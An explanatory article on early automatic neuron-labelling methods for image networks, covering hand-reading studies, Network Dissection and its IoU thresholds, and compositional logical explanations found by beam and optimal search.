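# Automatic neuron description in vision networks before language-model explainers

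## Reading neurons by hand, and what an automatic label must do

Automatic neuron description methods attach a short text, such as "dog" or "horizontal lines", to a single neuron in a trained neural network, so that a person can tell which inputs make the neuron respond. Researchers built the first such methods for image networks between 2017 and 2022. The main ones are Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect. Before that, people described neurons by hand, looking at the images that made a neuron respond most strongly and writing down what those images had in common. The automatic methods kept much of this procedure, as did the 2023 systems in which one language model describes the neurons of another.

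### Units, activation maps and receptive fields

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. A neuron is the part of a layer that produces one of these new numbers. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) prefer the word unit, which covers any part of a network that produces a single number, called its activation, for a given input. For image networks the two words mean much the same.

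Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional. In these networks, a unit (also called a channel or filter) is a small grid of weights that the network applies at many positions across the image. The standard test network for this research was AlexNet, from 2012. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, which move across the image in steps of four pixels (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*). A filter produces one activation at each position, so for each image it produces a grid of values, called its activation map. The map has 55 by 55 positions in AlexNet's first layer and 13 by 13 in the fifth. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the highest value in each small neighbourhood. After the last of these steps, called pool5, the map is 6 by 6. In the layers that follow, each of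 the 4,096 units produces a single activation per image instead of a map.

The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the input image that can influence one value in its activation map. In the first layer, this is the 11 by 11 pixels under the filter. It grows in deeper layers because each value depends on several values in the layer before, each with its own patch. The architecture determines the size, which in AlexNet is 19 pixels across at the first pooling step and 195 at pool5, for an image 224 pixels wide.

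To find out when a unit responds, researchers run a collection of images, called the probe set, through the network and record the unit's activations. The probe set need not be the training data. It limits what researchers can conclude, because a unit that responds only to lighthouses will seem inactive if the probe set contains no lighthouses.

### The study by Zhou and colleagues

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) carried out the hand-reading study that researchers later used as a point of comparison for their own methods, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They examined two networks with the same AlexNet architecture. ImageNet-CNN was trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort objects into 1,000 categories. Places-CNN was trained on 2.4 million photographs to sort scenes, such as offices, restaurants and streets, into 205 categories. They wanted to know whether Places-CNN would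 develop units for objects even though nobody had labelled any objects for it.

A preliminary experiment gave some reason to expect this. Zhou and colleagues took scenes that Places-CNN classified correctly and deleted segments one at a time, always choosing the segment whose removal lowered the score least, until the network misclassified the scene. For bedrooms, the remaining image included the bed in 87% of cases and the wall in only 28%.

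To read individual units, they first had to work out which part of an image each unit responded to. From a probe set of about 200,000 images, half objects and half scenes, they picked the images that activated each unit most. They then covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in one of these images with a random pattern, ran the image through the network again and recorded how much the activation changed. Moving the patch in steps of three pixels gave about 5,000 altered copies of each image. Together, the changes formed a map of the image's important regions, which were the places where covering a spot changed the activation a lot. Finally, they shifted each map to centre its strongest response and averaged the maps over the unit's top images.

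In deep layers, the measured receptive fields were much smaller than the calculated ones. At the first pooling step of Places-CNN the two nearly agreed (17.8 pixels measured, 19 calculated). In the fourth convolutional layer the measured field was 60 pixels across, against a calculated 131, and at pool5 it was 72 against 195. A pool5 unit could in principle respond to most of a scene, but in practice it depended on about a third of the scene's width. The measured fields made it possible to show people only the relevant region of each image.

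The people were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. For each unit a worker saw the 60 cut-out images that activated it most strongly, and had three things to do:

1. Name the theme that the images share, in any words.
2. Mark the images that do not fit the theme.
3. Put the theme into one of six groups, running from simple elements and colours through materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts and objects up to whole scenes.

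Zhou and colleagues did not give the workers a list of permitted words, because a fixed dictionary might have hidden interesting properties. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers could not submit the form without marking these as misfits.

A unit's score was the share of images that the worker left in the theme. In an example from Gale and colleagues, a unit scores 0.83 for "lamp" if 50 of its 60 images show lamps. Zhou and colleagues kept only units that scored above 75%, which was about 60% of the units in each layer. A unit could fail because it responded to a jumble of things or because it responded to one visual pattern for which the worker had no good phrase, and the procedure does not distinguish between the two.

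Among the units that passed, those in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements, while in deeper layers many responded to objects and scenes. Places-CNN had more object units than ImageNet-CNN, although only ImageNet-CNN was trained on object labels. In pool5 of Places-CNN, 15 units responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps; in ImageNet-CNN, 15 responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs. In Places-CNN, the number of units per object correlated more strongly with the number of scene categories for which that object is the best clue (0.84) than with how often it appears in scenes (0.54). Zhou and colleagues called these units object detectors, a name that Gale and colleagues reject. Zhou and colleagues also noted that 115 of the 256 pool5 units in Places-CNN did not detect objects, and did not rule out that the network represents scenes partly through textures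 or parts.

### What hand-reading costs

AlexNet is small by current standards, but its five convolutional layers have 1,376 units. A reader who looked at 60 image cut-outs for each unit would have to look at more than 82,000 to go through the network once.

One reader is also not enough, since people disagree about what they see. For the baseline descriptions in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), three independent raters per unit each wrote a short phrase and a confidence score. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had further raters judge the human descriptions of AlexNet's 1,376 units. These raters agreed with the descriptions of 882 units, ranging from about half the units in the second layer to three quarters in the fifth. A second group then judged the agreed descriptions and accepted 91% of them in the fifth layer but only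 76% to 83% in the other four. Objects and parts are apparently easier to name consistently than the textures and shapes of lower layers.

Judging each filter separately for every object class multiplies the work. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), two expert annotators answered one question for every combination of filter and object class. For each question, they looked at the filter's ten strongest responses within the class and decided whether the highlighted areas covered the same concept. They agreed on the type of filter in 79% of the questions.

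Labels written for one network also do not carry over to another. In the early layers, ImageNet-CNN and Places-CNN preferred similar images. Of the 100 images that most activated the second pooling layer, 55 were ImageNet photographs for ImageNet-CNN and 47 for Places-CNN. In the last layer before the output, the counts were 78 and 24. The two networks had the same architecture but ended up with different deep units.

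Language models have too many neurons to read by hand. GPT-2 XL, a text network from 2019, has 307,200 neurons of the kind researchers usually try to read, so at Zhou and colleagues' rate people would have to look at over 18 million items. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) deals with millions of features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a much larger set of rarely active features.

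### What a description claims

An automatic method has to produce the phrase that the Mechanical Turk worker wrote, and it needs a way to judge whether the phrase fits the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a description as an approximation, in words, of the function that takes an input and returns the unit's activation. Someone who has only the description should be able to predict which new inputs will activate the unit strongly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to text. If the description is "years between 2000 and 2003", the neuron should activate on "2001" and stay inactive on "pizza".

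A description can therefore fail in two ways. It can be too broad and cover inputs that leave the unit inactive, or too narrow and miss inputs that activate it. Let A be the set of probe inputs that strongly activate the unit, and C the set of probe inputs that fit the label. Then

- recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label;
- precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|, the share of inputs fitting the label that strongly activate the unit.

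Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a probe set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, the label "animal" is too broad but can still have high recall, and "dog" is too narrow but can still have high precision, so neither measure is enough alone. When a real unit's label is too broad, it often leaves out context, as when a unit that responds only to flying birds is labelled "bird". Labels that are too narrow are typical for polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, when the label names only one of them. Precision and recall also depend on the threshold for strong activation. Oikarinen and colleagues count a top fraction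 of the probe set, for example 5%, while Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero.

Zhou and colleagues use "precision" for what is called recall here. They treat the unit as a classifier and ask what fraction of the images it picks out are lamps. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the unit, which swaps the two terms. All 60 images were chosen because they activated the unit strongly, so the workers never saw a lamp that left it inactive, and the 75% criterion tests only recall.

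That gap shows up in Zhou and colleagues' own findings. Each of the six lamp units in pool5 responded to a particular type of lamp, so "lamp" is too broad a label for all of them, yet each could still score perfectly on the 75% test. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by using pool5 units to mark out objects in the SUN database, 8,220 scene images in which people had already outlined the objects. Lamps that a unit missed would then count against it. They judged the performance of many units very high, but the method needed fully annotated images and worked only for units whose label matched an annotated category.

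### The later language-model explainers

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in place of a human reader to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes their steps. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 text excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL (a token is a word or a piece of one) and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each of the 307,200 neurons, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with the activation beside each, and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by using only the description to predict its activation at each token of excerpts not used to write the description. The score is the correlation between predicted and real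 activations, so a perfect simulation scores 1 and a useless one about 0. OpenAI's own summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues, who count about 1,700, found high error rates even in a random sample of 300 of those. The vast majority of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did.

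## Matching neurons to labeled concepts with Network Dissection

In the hand-reading study, the test on the SUN images could show when a lamp unit missed lamps, because people had already outlined every lamp. Network Dissection uses the same kind of images to choose each unit's label. Bau and colleagues collected images whose regions people had already named, recorded which regions activate each unit most strongly, and compared these with the regions of every named concept. The concept with the best overlap becomes the unit's label, without anyone having to inspect the unit.

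### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues call their image collection Broden, for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. It combines five older datasets and covers six categories of concept.

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
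| texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| colour | 11 | computed automatically | 59,250 |

Bau and colleagues give the total as 1,197 concepts, although the category counts add up to 1,376, and they do not explain the difference. They may have counted some words in two categories, since a door can be an object or part of a cabinet.

Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program gives every pixel one of eleven common colour names. A pixel can have several labels at once.

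The five datasets used different words for some of the same concepts, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms to give each concept one English word. They excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", dropped every concept with fewer than ten images, and ignored words for position, such as "left" and "top". A black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" gets the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit that responds only to the front legs of cats can therefore be labeled "cat" or "leg", but nothing more exact.

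### The labour behind the labels

One expert annotator outlined and named the contents of about 25,000 images for ADE20K, as described in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016). New kinds of object kept turning up, so the annotator used a growing dictionary instead of a fixed list of names. It reached 3,169 names. Six months later, the same person annotated 61 of the images again, and 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The other pixels split almost evenly between outlines drawn differently, objects named differently (a big car was once a "car" and once a "truck") and objects missed in one of the two rounds. On 20 images, two experienced outside annotators disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels, largely because they left out many objects.

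According to Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues in *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation*, six in-house annotators took three months to label the 10,103 images in Pascal-Context. At three to five minutes per image, the work took between 500 and 850 hours. The team paid more for in-house staff because online workers drew less accurate outlines.

The material labels came from about 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers, who selected surfaces in photographs and named what they were made of, as *Crowdsourcing creates a database of surfaces* (2013) reports. *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) presents 5,640 images from the web, each labeled with one or more of 47 adjectives for its texture. The textures didn't need to be outlined because they fill the whole image.

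Errors in the annotations affect Network Dissection's scores. If an annotator missed a car, a car unit gets a lower score for responding to it.

### The algorithm

Bau and colleagues apply the same steps to every convolutional unit of a trained network. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

1. **Collect the activation maps.** Run every Broden image x through the network and store the map A_k(x) that unit k produces.
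2. **Set a threshold for each unit.** Pool the unit's values from all positions in all images, and choose T_k so that only 0.5% of them lie above it. In symbols, P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005, where a_k is a single value of the unit.
3. **Enlarge the maps.** An activation map is much coarser than the image, so scale it up to the resolution of the labels. Bilinear interpolation fills in the missing values as weighted averages of the nearest known ones. The result is S_k(x).
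4. **Binarize.** Keep the pixels where S_k(x) is at least T_k. They form the unit's mask M_k(x), and all other pixels count as inactive.
5. **Compare with every concept.** Let L_c(x) be the pixels of image x that have label c. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

 IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

6. **Choose the label.** Take the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept.

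Each unit needs its own threshold because activation sizes differ between units. The threshold is also strict. AlexNet's fifth layer has 13 by 13 positions, so 0.5% is less than one position per image on average, and the mask is empty in many images.

Both sums in the formula add up pixels across images, so a few large regions can outweigh many small ones. They include only images with at least one label from the same category as c. Images from the texture dataset, for example, have no object labels. If they were included when scoring a dog unit, correctly responding to a dog in one of them would lower the unit's score.

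Bau and colleagues compare layers or networks by their number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. They report that moving the cut-off away from 0.04 changes the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for estimating what share of a network's units people can interpret.

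### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

Concept pixels outside the mask and mask pixels outside the concept both lower a label's IoU. If p is the share of the mask that lies on the concept and q is the share of the concept that lies in the mask, then 1/IoU = 1/p + 1/q − 1.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels, the concept covers 2%, and the two overlap on 0.2%. The union is 0.5 + 2 − 0.2 = 2.3%, so

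IoU = 0.2 / 2.3 = 0.087.

This score is more than twice the cut-off, so the unit counts as a detector. But only 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the mask lies on the concept, and the mask covers only 0.2/2 = 10% of the concept. Such a score is not unusual. In Bau and colleagues' examples from ResNet-152, a much deeper network than AlexNet, the two best units for "house" score 0.142 and 0.087, and the best unit for "train" scores 0.293.

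The cut-off is lower still. For a concept that covers 2% of the pixels, a unit passes if its mask overlaps the concept on just under 0.1% of the pixels, so its label can be wrong for about 80% of the pixels where it is active. A mask of the same size placed at random would overlap the concept on only 0.01% of the pixels and score 0.004, about a tenth of the cut-off.

The fixed mask size partly explains the low scores. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers more, the score is highest when the mask lies entirely inside the concept. The overlap is then 0.5% of the pixels, and the union is the whole concept.

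| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |

Under this calculation, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can never get a detector, however reliably a unit responds to it. Colours are the clearest case because eleven names divide up all the pixels, so the average colour covers 9% and has a ceiling of 0.055. Large background classes have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues found that a single fixed map of sky, wall, building and floor, applied to every ADE20K image, gets 20.9% of the pixels right. These four classes must therefore cover more than 5% each on average, so their typical ceiling is below 0.10 if the mask covers 0.5% of those images.

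The ceiling is exact only if the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels counted. The sums leave out images without labels from the concept's category, so the mask's actual share can be higher or lower. If texture images made up a tenth of the collection and a unit responded only to them, its mask would cover 5% of the pixels counted for textures, and the ceiling for a large texture would be ten times higher. A unit active mostly in other images would have a lower ceiling. Colours need no such adjustment because every image has colour labels.

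The size of the mask also affects which label a unit gets. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou and Bau's group varied the threshold from the top 0.25% of values to the top 4%. With a looser threshold, more units got general labels such as colours and textures. For example, one unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses both became detectors of brown. This is probably partly because a larger mask raises the maximum score that large concepts can reach. With a threshold tighter than 0.5%, the method found fewer objects. The group chose 0.5% to find the specific concept to which a unit is most sensitive, so the label describes only the strongest responses.

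### How the labels compare with human descriptions

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used the AlexNet trained to classify scenes, for which human descriptions already existed. They tested only units for which raters had already accepted a human description. Raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, together with a phrase, and answered yes or no on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Each phrase was either a human description or a Network Dissection label, and the raters did not know which.

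| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human descriptions judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Network Dissection did best in the last convolutional layer, conv5, and worst in the first, conv1. The reported percentages exclude units that people could not describe. Across all units, the method found an acceptable label for about 138 of 256 in conv5 and 21 of 96 in conv1.

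The gap between the method's labels and human labels depends on the kind of concept. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels for object units in conv5, against 90% of the human ones. For texture units in the same layer, the figures were 39% and 96%. Within conv5, the method did better than people only on scene units, with 86% against 81%, but there were just 21 of them. In conv1, nearly all the units that people could describe responded to colours or textures, and raters accepted 44% of the method's labels for the colour units and 26% for the texture units.

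Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, which has few words for simple patterns. Examples in their published figures support this. In conv1 of the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, people described one unit as "blue", while the method labelled it "sky". A filter in this layer covers only 11 by 11 pixels, too small an area to distinguish a sky from a blue wall. The method chose "sky" because the unit's mask overlapped more with the regions labelled "sky" than with those labelled "blue". In the scene network, the method labelled one unit "veined" where people wrote "green".

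Other disagreements are harder to settle. For one conv4 unit, the method chose "crosswalk" where people wrote "horizontal lines", and for another it chose "chequered" where people wrote "windows". Either label could fairly summarize the same images, and the top images alone may not show which is better. Like the workers in the hand-reading study, these raters could not notice when a label was too broad, but the IoU score penalizes such labels.

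### Which concepts appear where

In the same AlexNet, the kinds of concept that units respond to change with depth. Of the 57 describable units in conv1, 36 responded to colours and 2 to objects. In conv5, 12 of 194 responded to colours and 114 to objects. This matches what Mechanical Turk workers had found by hand. Deeper networks also had more detectors. ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

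The training data also mattered. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of four networks.

| Network | Training images | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet (objects) | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places (scenes) | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet (objects) | 858 | 75 |
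| ResNet | Places (scenes) | 774 | 84 |

Scene training produced detectors for a wider range of objects in both architectures, although the total number of detectors fell in ResNet. The most common detectors were for dogs in the networks trained on ImageNet, water in the scene-trained AlexNet, and airplanes in the scene-trained ResNet.

Comparing architectures by their number of unique detectors may favour large networks, as Bau and colleagues note. When they replaced the top layers of AlexNet with a simple average and tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, the network had many more detectors at almost the same accuracy. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more concepts. The number of concepts also does not measure how well a network works. Randomly mixing the units of a layer cut the number by 80%, although the mixed layer carries the same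 information.

Bau and colleagues also tested self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as reordering the shuffled pieces of an image. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One network, trained to colour black-and-white photographs, had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received a coloured image as input. Another, trained to predict sound from video frames, had some units for cars and for people's heads. Bau and colleagues suggest that units learn to represent whatever concepts the task requires.

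Some training choices also changed the number of detectors. Removing dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, gave more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales activations within each layer during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Four copies of AlexNet trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors.

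Because the method is automatic, the researchers could also label the same units many times during training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. One unit detected roads before it detected cars. In another experiment, reported in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, they continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places. Only 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their label, and one unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. Of the 117 units that changed, 109 took on a concept similar to the old one in shape, texture, colour or type of object. Labels can therefore go out of date when someone trains a network further, and running the method again takes much less work than asking people to label the units again.

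### Replacing hand labels with a segmentation model

The 2017 method works only on images that people have annotated. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction by using a segmentation model, a network that predicts a label for every pixel of an image. The model's predictions replace the human labels L_c(x) in the formula. Colour labels still come from a fixed rule that turns pixel values into names.

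The new version also sets the threshold at the top 1% of a unit's values instead of the top 0.5%, which doubles the highest IoU a large concept can reach, but it keeps the IoU cut-off at 4%. The probe set consists of ordinary scene photographs that were not used to train the network. The vocabulary has 335 object classes, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. It is larger than Broden's mainly because it counts the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object class as separate parts, which account for 1,340 of the 1,452 parts. It no longer includes whole scenes or textures.

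Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied Network Dissection to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained to classify photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, the units matched only 28 object classes but 25 parts, the most of any layer. As in AlexNet, units that match objects appear mostly at the end of the network, even though its training used no object labels.

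One unit in conv5_3 responded to airplanes. Its IoU with the airplane regions was only 9.0%, so Bau and colleagues also tested it as a classifier. On ImageNet photographs the network had never seen, they predicted "airplane" whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded a fixed value. This separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. IoU measures only how well a unit's mask matches the airplane's outline, so a unit with a low IoU can still be a good sign that an image contains an airplane.

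The reference model makes mistakes, which affect the units' scores. Its average IoU with human labels was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If the model misses a lamp, a lamp unit that responds to it scores lower. If the unit and the model make the same mistake, such as identifying a round white vase as a lamp, the unit scores higher. The published scores do not separate the model's errors from the unit's.

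The new method can label units in networks that generate images, which was not possible with hand labels. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network, a type of network that learns to produce realistic pictures, trained here on kitchens. Each picture is new, so no one has annotated it, but the segmentation model can label it right away. In the layer with the most concepts, 19 units matched objects and 41 matched parts. The group also switched off some of these units to find out whether they affect the picture, which cannot be determined from a matching score.

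### The human work that remains

Network Dissection labels units automatically, so people no longer need to inspect them one by one. With the faster code in CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, labelling the units of ResNet18 takes about 20 minutes, and the larger DenseNet161 takes about two hours. The labels differ slightly from those of the original code because the faster version enlarges the activation maps differently.

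People still have to choose the concepts and mark them in images. This work grows with the number of concepts, not the number of units. The 2020 version reduces it, but the segmentation model was trained on ADE20K, so its vocabulary of objects and parts comes from the single annotator who named everything in those images. A concept missing from that vocabulary, such as the corner of a room, cannot become a label. Adding a concept requires finding and outlining enough examples, which takes longest for rare concepts. By the end of the ADE20K project, a new object class appeared only once in every 300 outlined segments.

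Researchers also choose the thresholds and decide to give each unit one word. For example, one GoogLeNet unit responds to both horses and dogs. Its best match is "dog", with an IoU of 0.152, so every horse that activates the unit counts as an error against that label.

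## Describing a neuron with several concepts joined by logic

Network Dissection gives each unit the one concept with the highest IoU, so a unit that responds to several things gets a label for only one of them. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) illustrates this with unit 106 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. Network Dissection labels this unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, just above the cut-off of 0.04. But the unit also responds to tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, which all count as errors against that label.

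When Mu and Andreas let the label combine three concepts, the IoU rose to 0.12, and with ten concepts it reached 0.17. The ten-concept label joins eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings. A reader can tell from this list that the unit responds to sports fields in general.

### Formulas over concepts

Mu and Andreas combine concepts with three logical operators, which work pixel by pixel:

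- "A OR B" covers the pixels that have label A, label B or both.
- "A AND B" covers the pixels that have both labels.
- "A AND NOT B" covers the pixels that have label A but not label B.

AND is useful because a pixel in Broden can have several labels. The pixels of a red car are labeled both "car" and "red", and every pixel in a photograph of a dining room has the scene label "dining room". "Table AND dining room" therefore covers only tables in dining rooms.

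A formula can be part of a longer one, and a formula's length is the number of concepts in it. The procedure is the same as in Network Dissection, except that the IoU compares the unit's mask with the pixels the formula covers. For formulas of length 1, the two methods are identical.

The probe images came from ADE20K, for which Broden has 1,105 concepts. These concepts can form about 12 billion formulas of length 3, counting different orders separately, so Mu and Andreas could not score them all.

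### The beam search

Instead, they used a beam search, which builds formulas one concept at a time and keeps only the best few at each step.

1. Score every single concept by its IoU with the unit's mask, and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of these ten to every other concept with OR, AND and AND NOT. This gives about 33,000 new formulas.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a maximum length N, and return the formula with the highest IoU.

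For unit 483 of the same layer, the method finds "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The table shows how a search could reach this formula. The percentages are invented, and the unit's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels.

| Formula | Pixels covered | Overlap with the mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2.0% | 0.20% | 2.30% | 0.087 |
| water OR river | 2.3% | 0.30% | 2.50% | 0.120 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1.1% | 0.25% | 1.35% | 0.185 |

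Adding "river" raises the score because the unit is active on many river pixels. Excluding blue pixels loses a little of the overlap but removes far more pixels where the unit is inactive.

If a formula has overlap *I* and union *U*, and joining a new concept with OR adds *a* active pixels and *b* inactive ones, the new IoU is (*I* + *a*) / (*U* + *b*). This is higher than the old IoU whenever *a*/*b* is greater than *I*/*U*. AND NOT raises the IoU when the ratio of active to inactive pixels it removes is below *I*/*U*.

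### What the formulas showed in ResNet-18

The mean IoU over the layer's 512 units rose from 0.059 with formulas of length 1 to 0.099 with formulas of length 10. Longer formulas added little, so Mu and Andreas used length 10 for the rest of their analysis. Since 0.099 is still low, the formulas leave much of the units' behaviour unexplained. They suggest that some activations are noise, that some units make mistakes, and that some respond to concepts missing from Broden.

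They then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units to see whether the concepts in each one belonged together. In 88 units (69%) they found a meaningful combination, of one of three kinds:

- **Related concepts (50 units).** The concepts look alike and also have related meanings, such as several kinds of tower or several things found in bathrooms.
- **A shared look without related meanings (28 units).** One formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The unit responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
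- **A narrower version of a concept (10 units).** These formulas have the form "A AND NOT B", like the one for water that is not blue.

The other 40 units (31%) were polysemantic.

The search produces the formulas automatically, but a person had to read them to sort the units. A reader who didn't notice the rails in the images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" would have counted that unit as polysemantic, because the formula alone doesn't show what the images have in common. The 31% therefore depends partly on how well the readers spotted visual similarities. It also comes from a sample of one layer in one network, and sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way.

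Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a text network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The concepts were mostly words and parts of speech in either sentence. One unit responded mainly when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not. Units with higher IoU tended to be active on inputs that the network got wrong, with a correlation of −0.60 between IoU and accuracy. In the image network, the correlation was 0.31. Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the text concepts, since simple rules about words are too crude for judging what follows from a sentence. They argue that a unit that matches such a rule well is probably relying on a misleading shortcut.

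### Longer formulas fit better but are harder to read

Raising the maximum formula length cannot lower the best possible IoU, because the shorter formulas remain available. Some of the increase from 0.059 to 0.099 therefore comes from having more formulas to choose from.

Joining a concept to a formula with OR can raise the score even if the unit is inactive on most of the concept's pixels. At an IoU of 0.05, the new concept only has to add more than one active pixel for every 20 inactive ones, so the unit can be inactive on 95% of the concept's pixels. Since a unit is active on only 0.5% of all pixels, a concept must still activate it about ten times more often than average to qualify. A common concept is unlikely to do this by chance. Rare concepts are more likely to, because they appear in only a few images and the search tries more than a thousand concepts at every step. The search also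 scores formulas on the same images that it uses to choose them, so the score does not reveal these chance matches.

Longer formulas also make units look more specialized. At length 1, 42% of the labels belonged to a single unit, and 15 units shared the label "pool table". At length 3, 97% of the formulas were unique, and at length 10 all of them were. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that units specialize much more than Network Dissection suggests. But some of the increase must come from the number of possible formulas, because two units are unlikely to get the same one out of billions. For example, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as different formulas, although both describe units that respond to bathroom fixtures.

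Long formulas are also harder to read. In the formula for unit 106, the exclusions of football fields and railings apply to all eight kinds of sports ground, because the search joins each new concept to the whole formula before it. But the exclusions come last, after "badminton court", so a reader following the usual rules of logic would apply them only to badminton courts.

### What beam search misses

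Beam search drops a partial formula that scores badly, even if adding one more concept would have made it the best. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) measured how often this happens by building a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU.

For each partial formula, the algorithm estimates the highest IoU that any extension could reach and a guaranteed minimum. It discards a partial formula if its highest possible IoU is below another's guaranteed minimum. It then examines the most promising remaining formula, and repeats the process until none are left.

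The estimates come from pixel counts. If concept A covers 30 of the unit's active pixels and concept B covers 20, then "A OR B" covers between 30 and 50 of them, and "A AND B" covers at most 20. Calculating these limits is much faster than comparing masks pixel by pixel. For pixels with only one label, the counts give the exact result.

The guarantee covers only formulas that use each concept once and are built by adding one concept at a time. The search excludes formulas such as "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)".

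La Rosa and Gilpin compared the optimal formulas with those that beam search found on Broden for three scene-classification networks. The mean IoUs in the table cover only the units where the two methods disagreed.

| Network | Units with a different formula | Units with a higher-scoring formula | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | about 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
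| AlexNet | 23% | about 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | about 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Beam search often missed the best formula, but the formula it found scored nearly as well. In AlexNet and DenseNet, the scores were also close to the 0.04 cut-off, where labels mean little.

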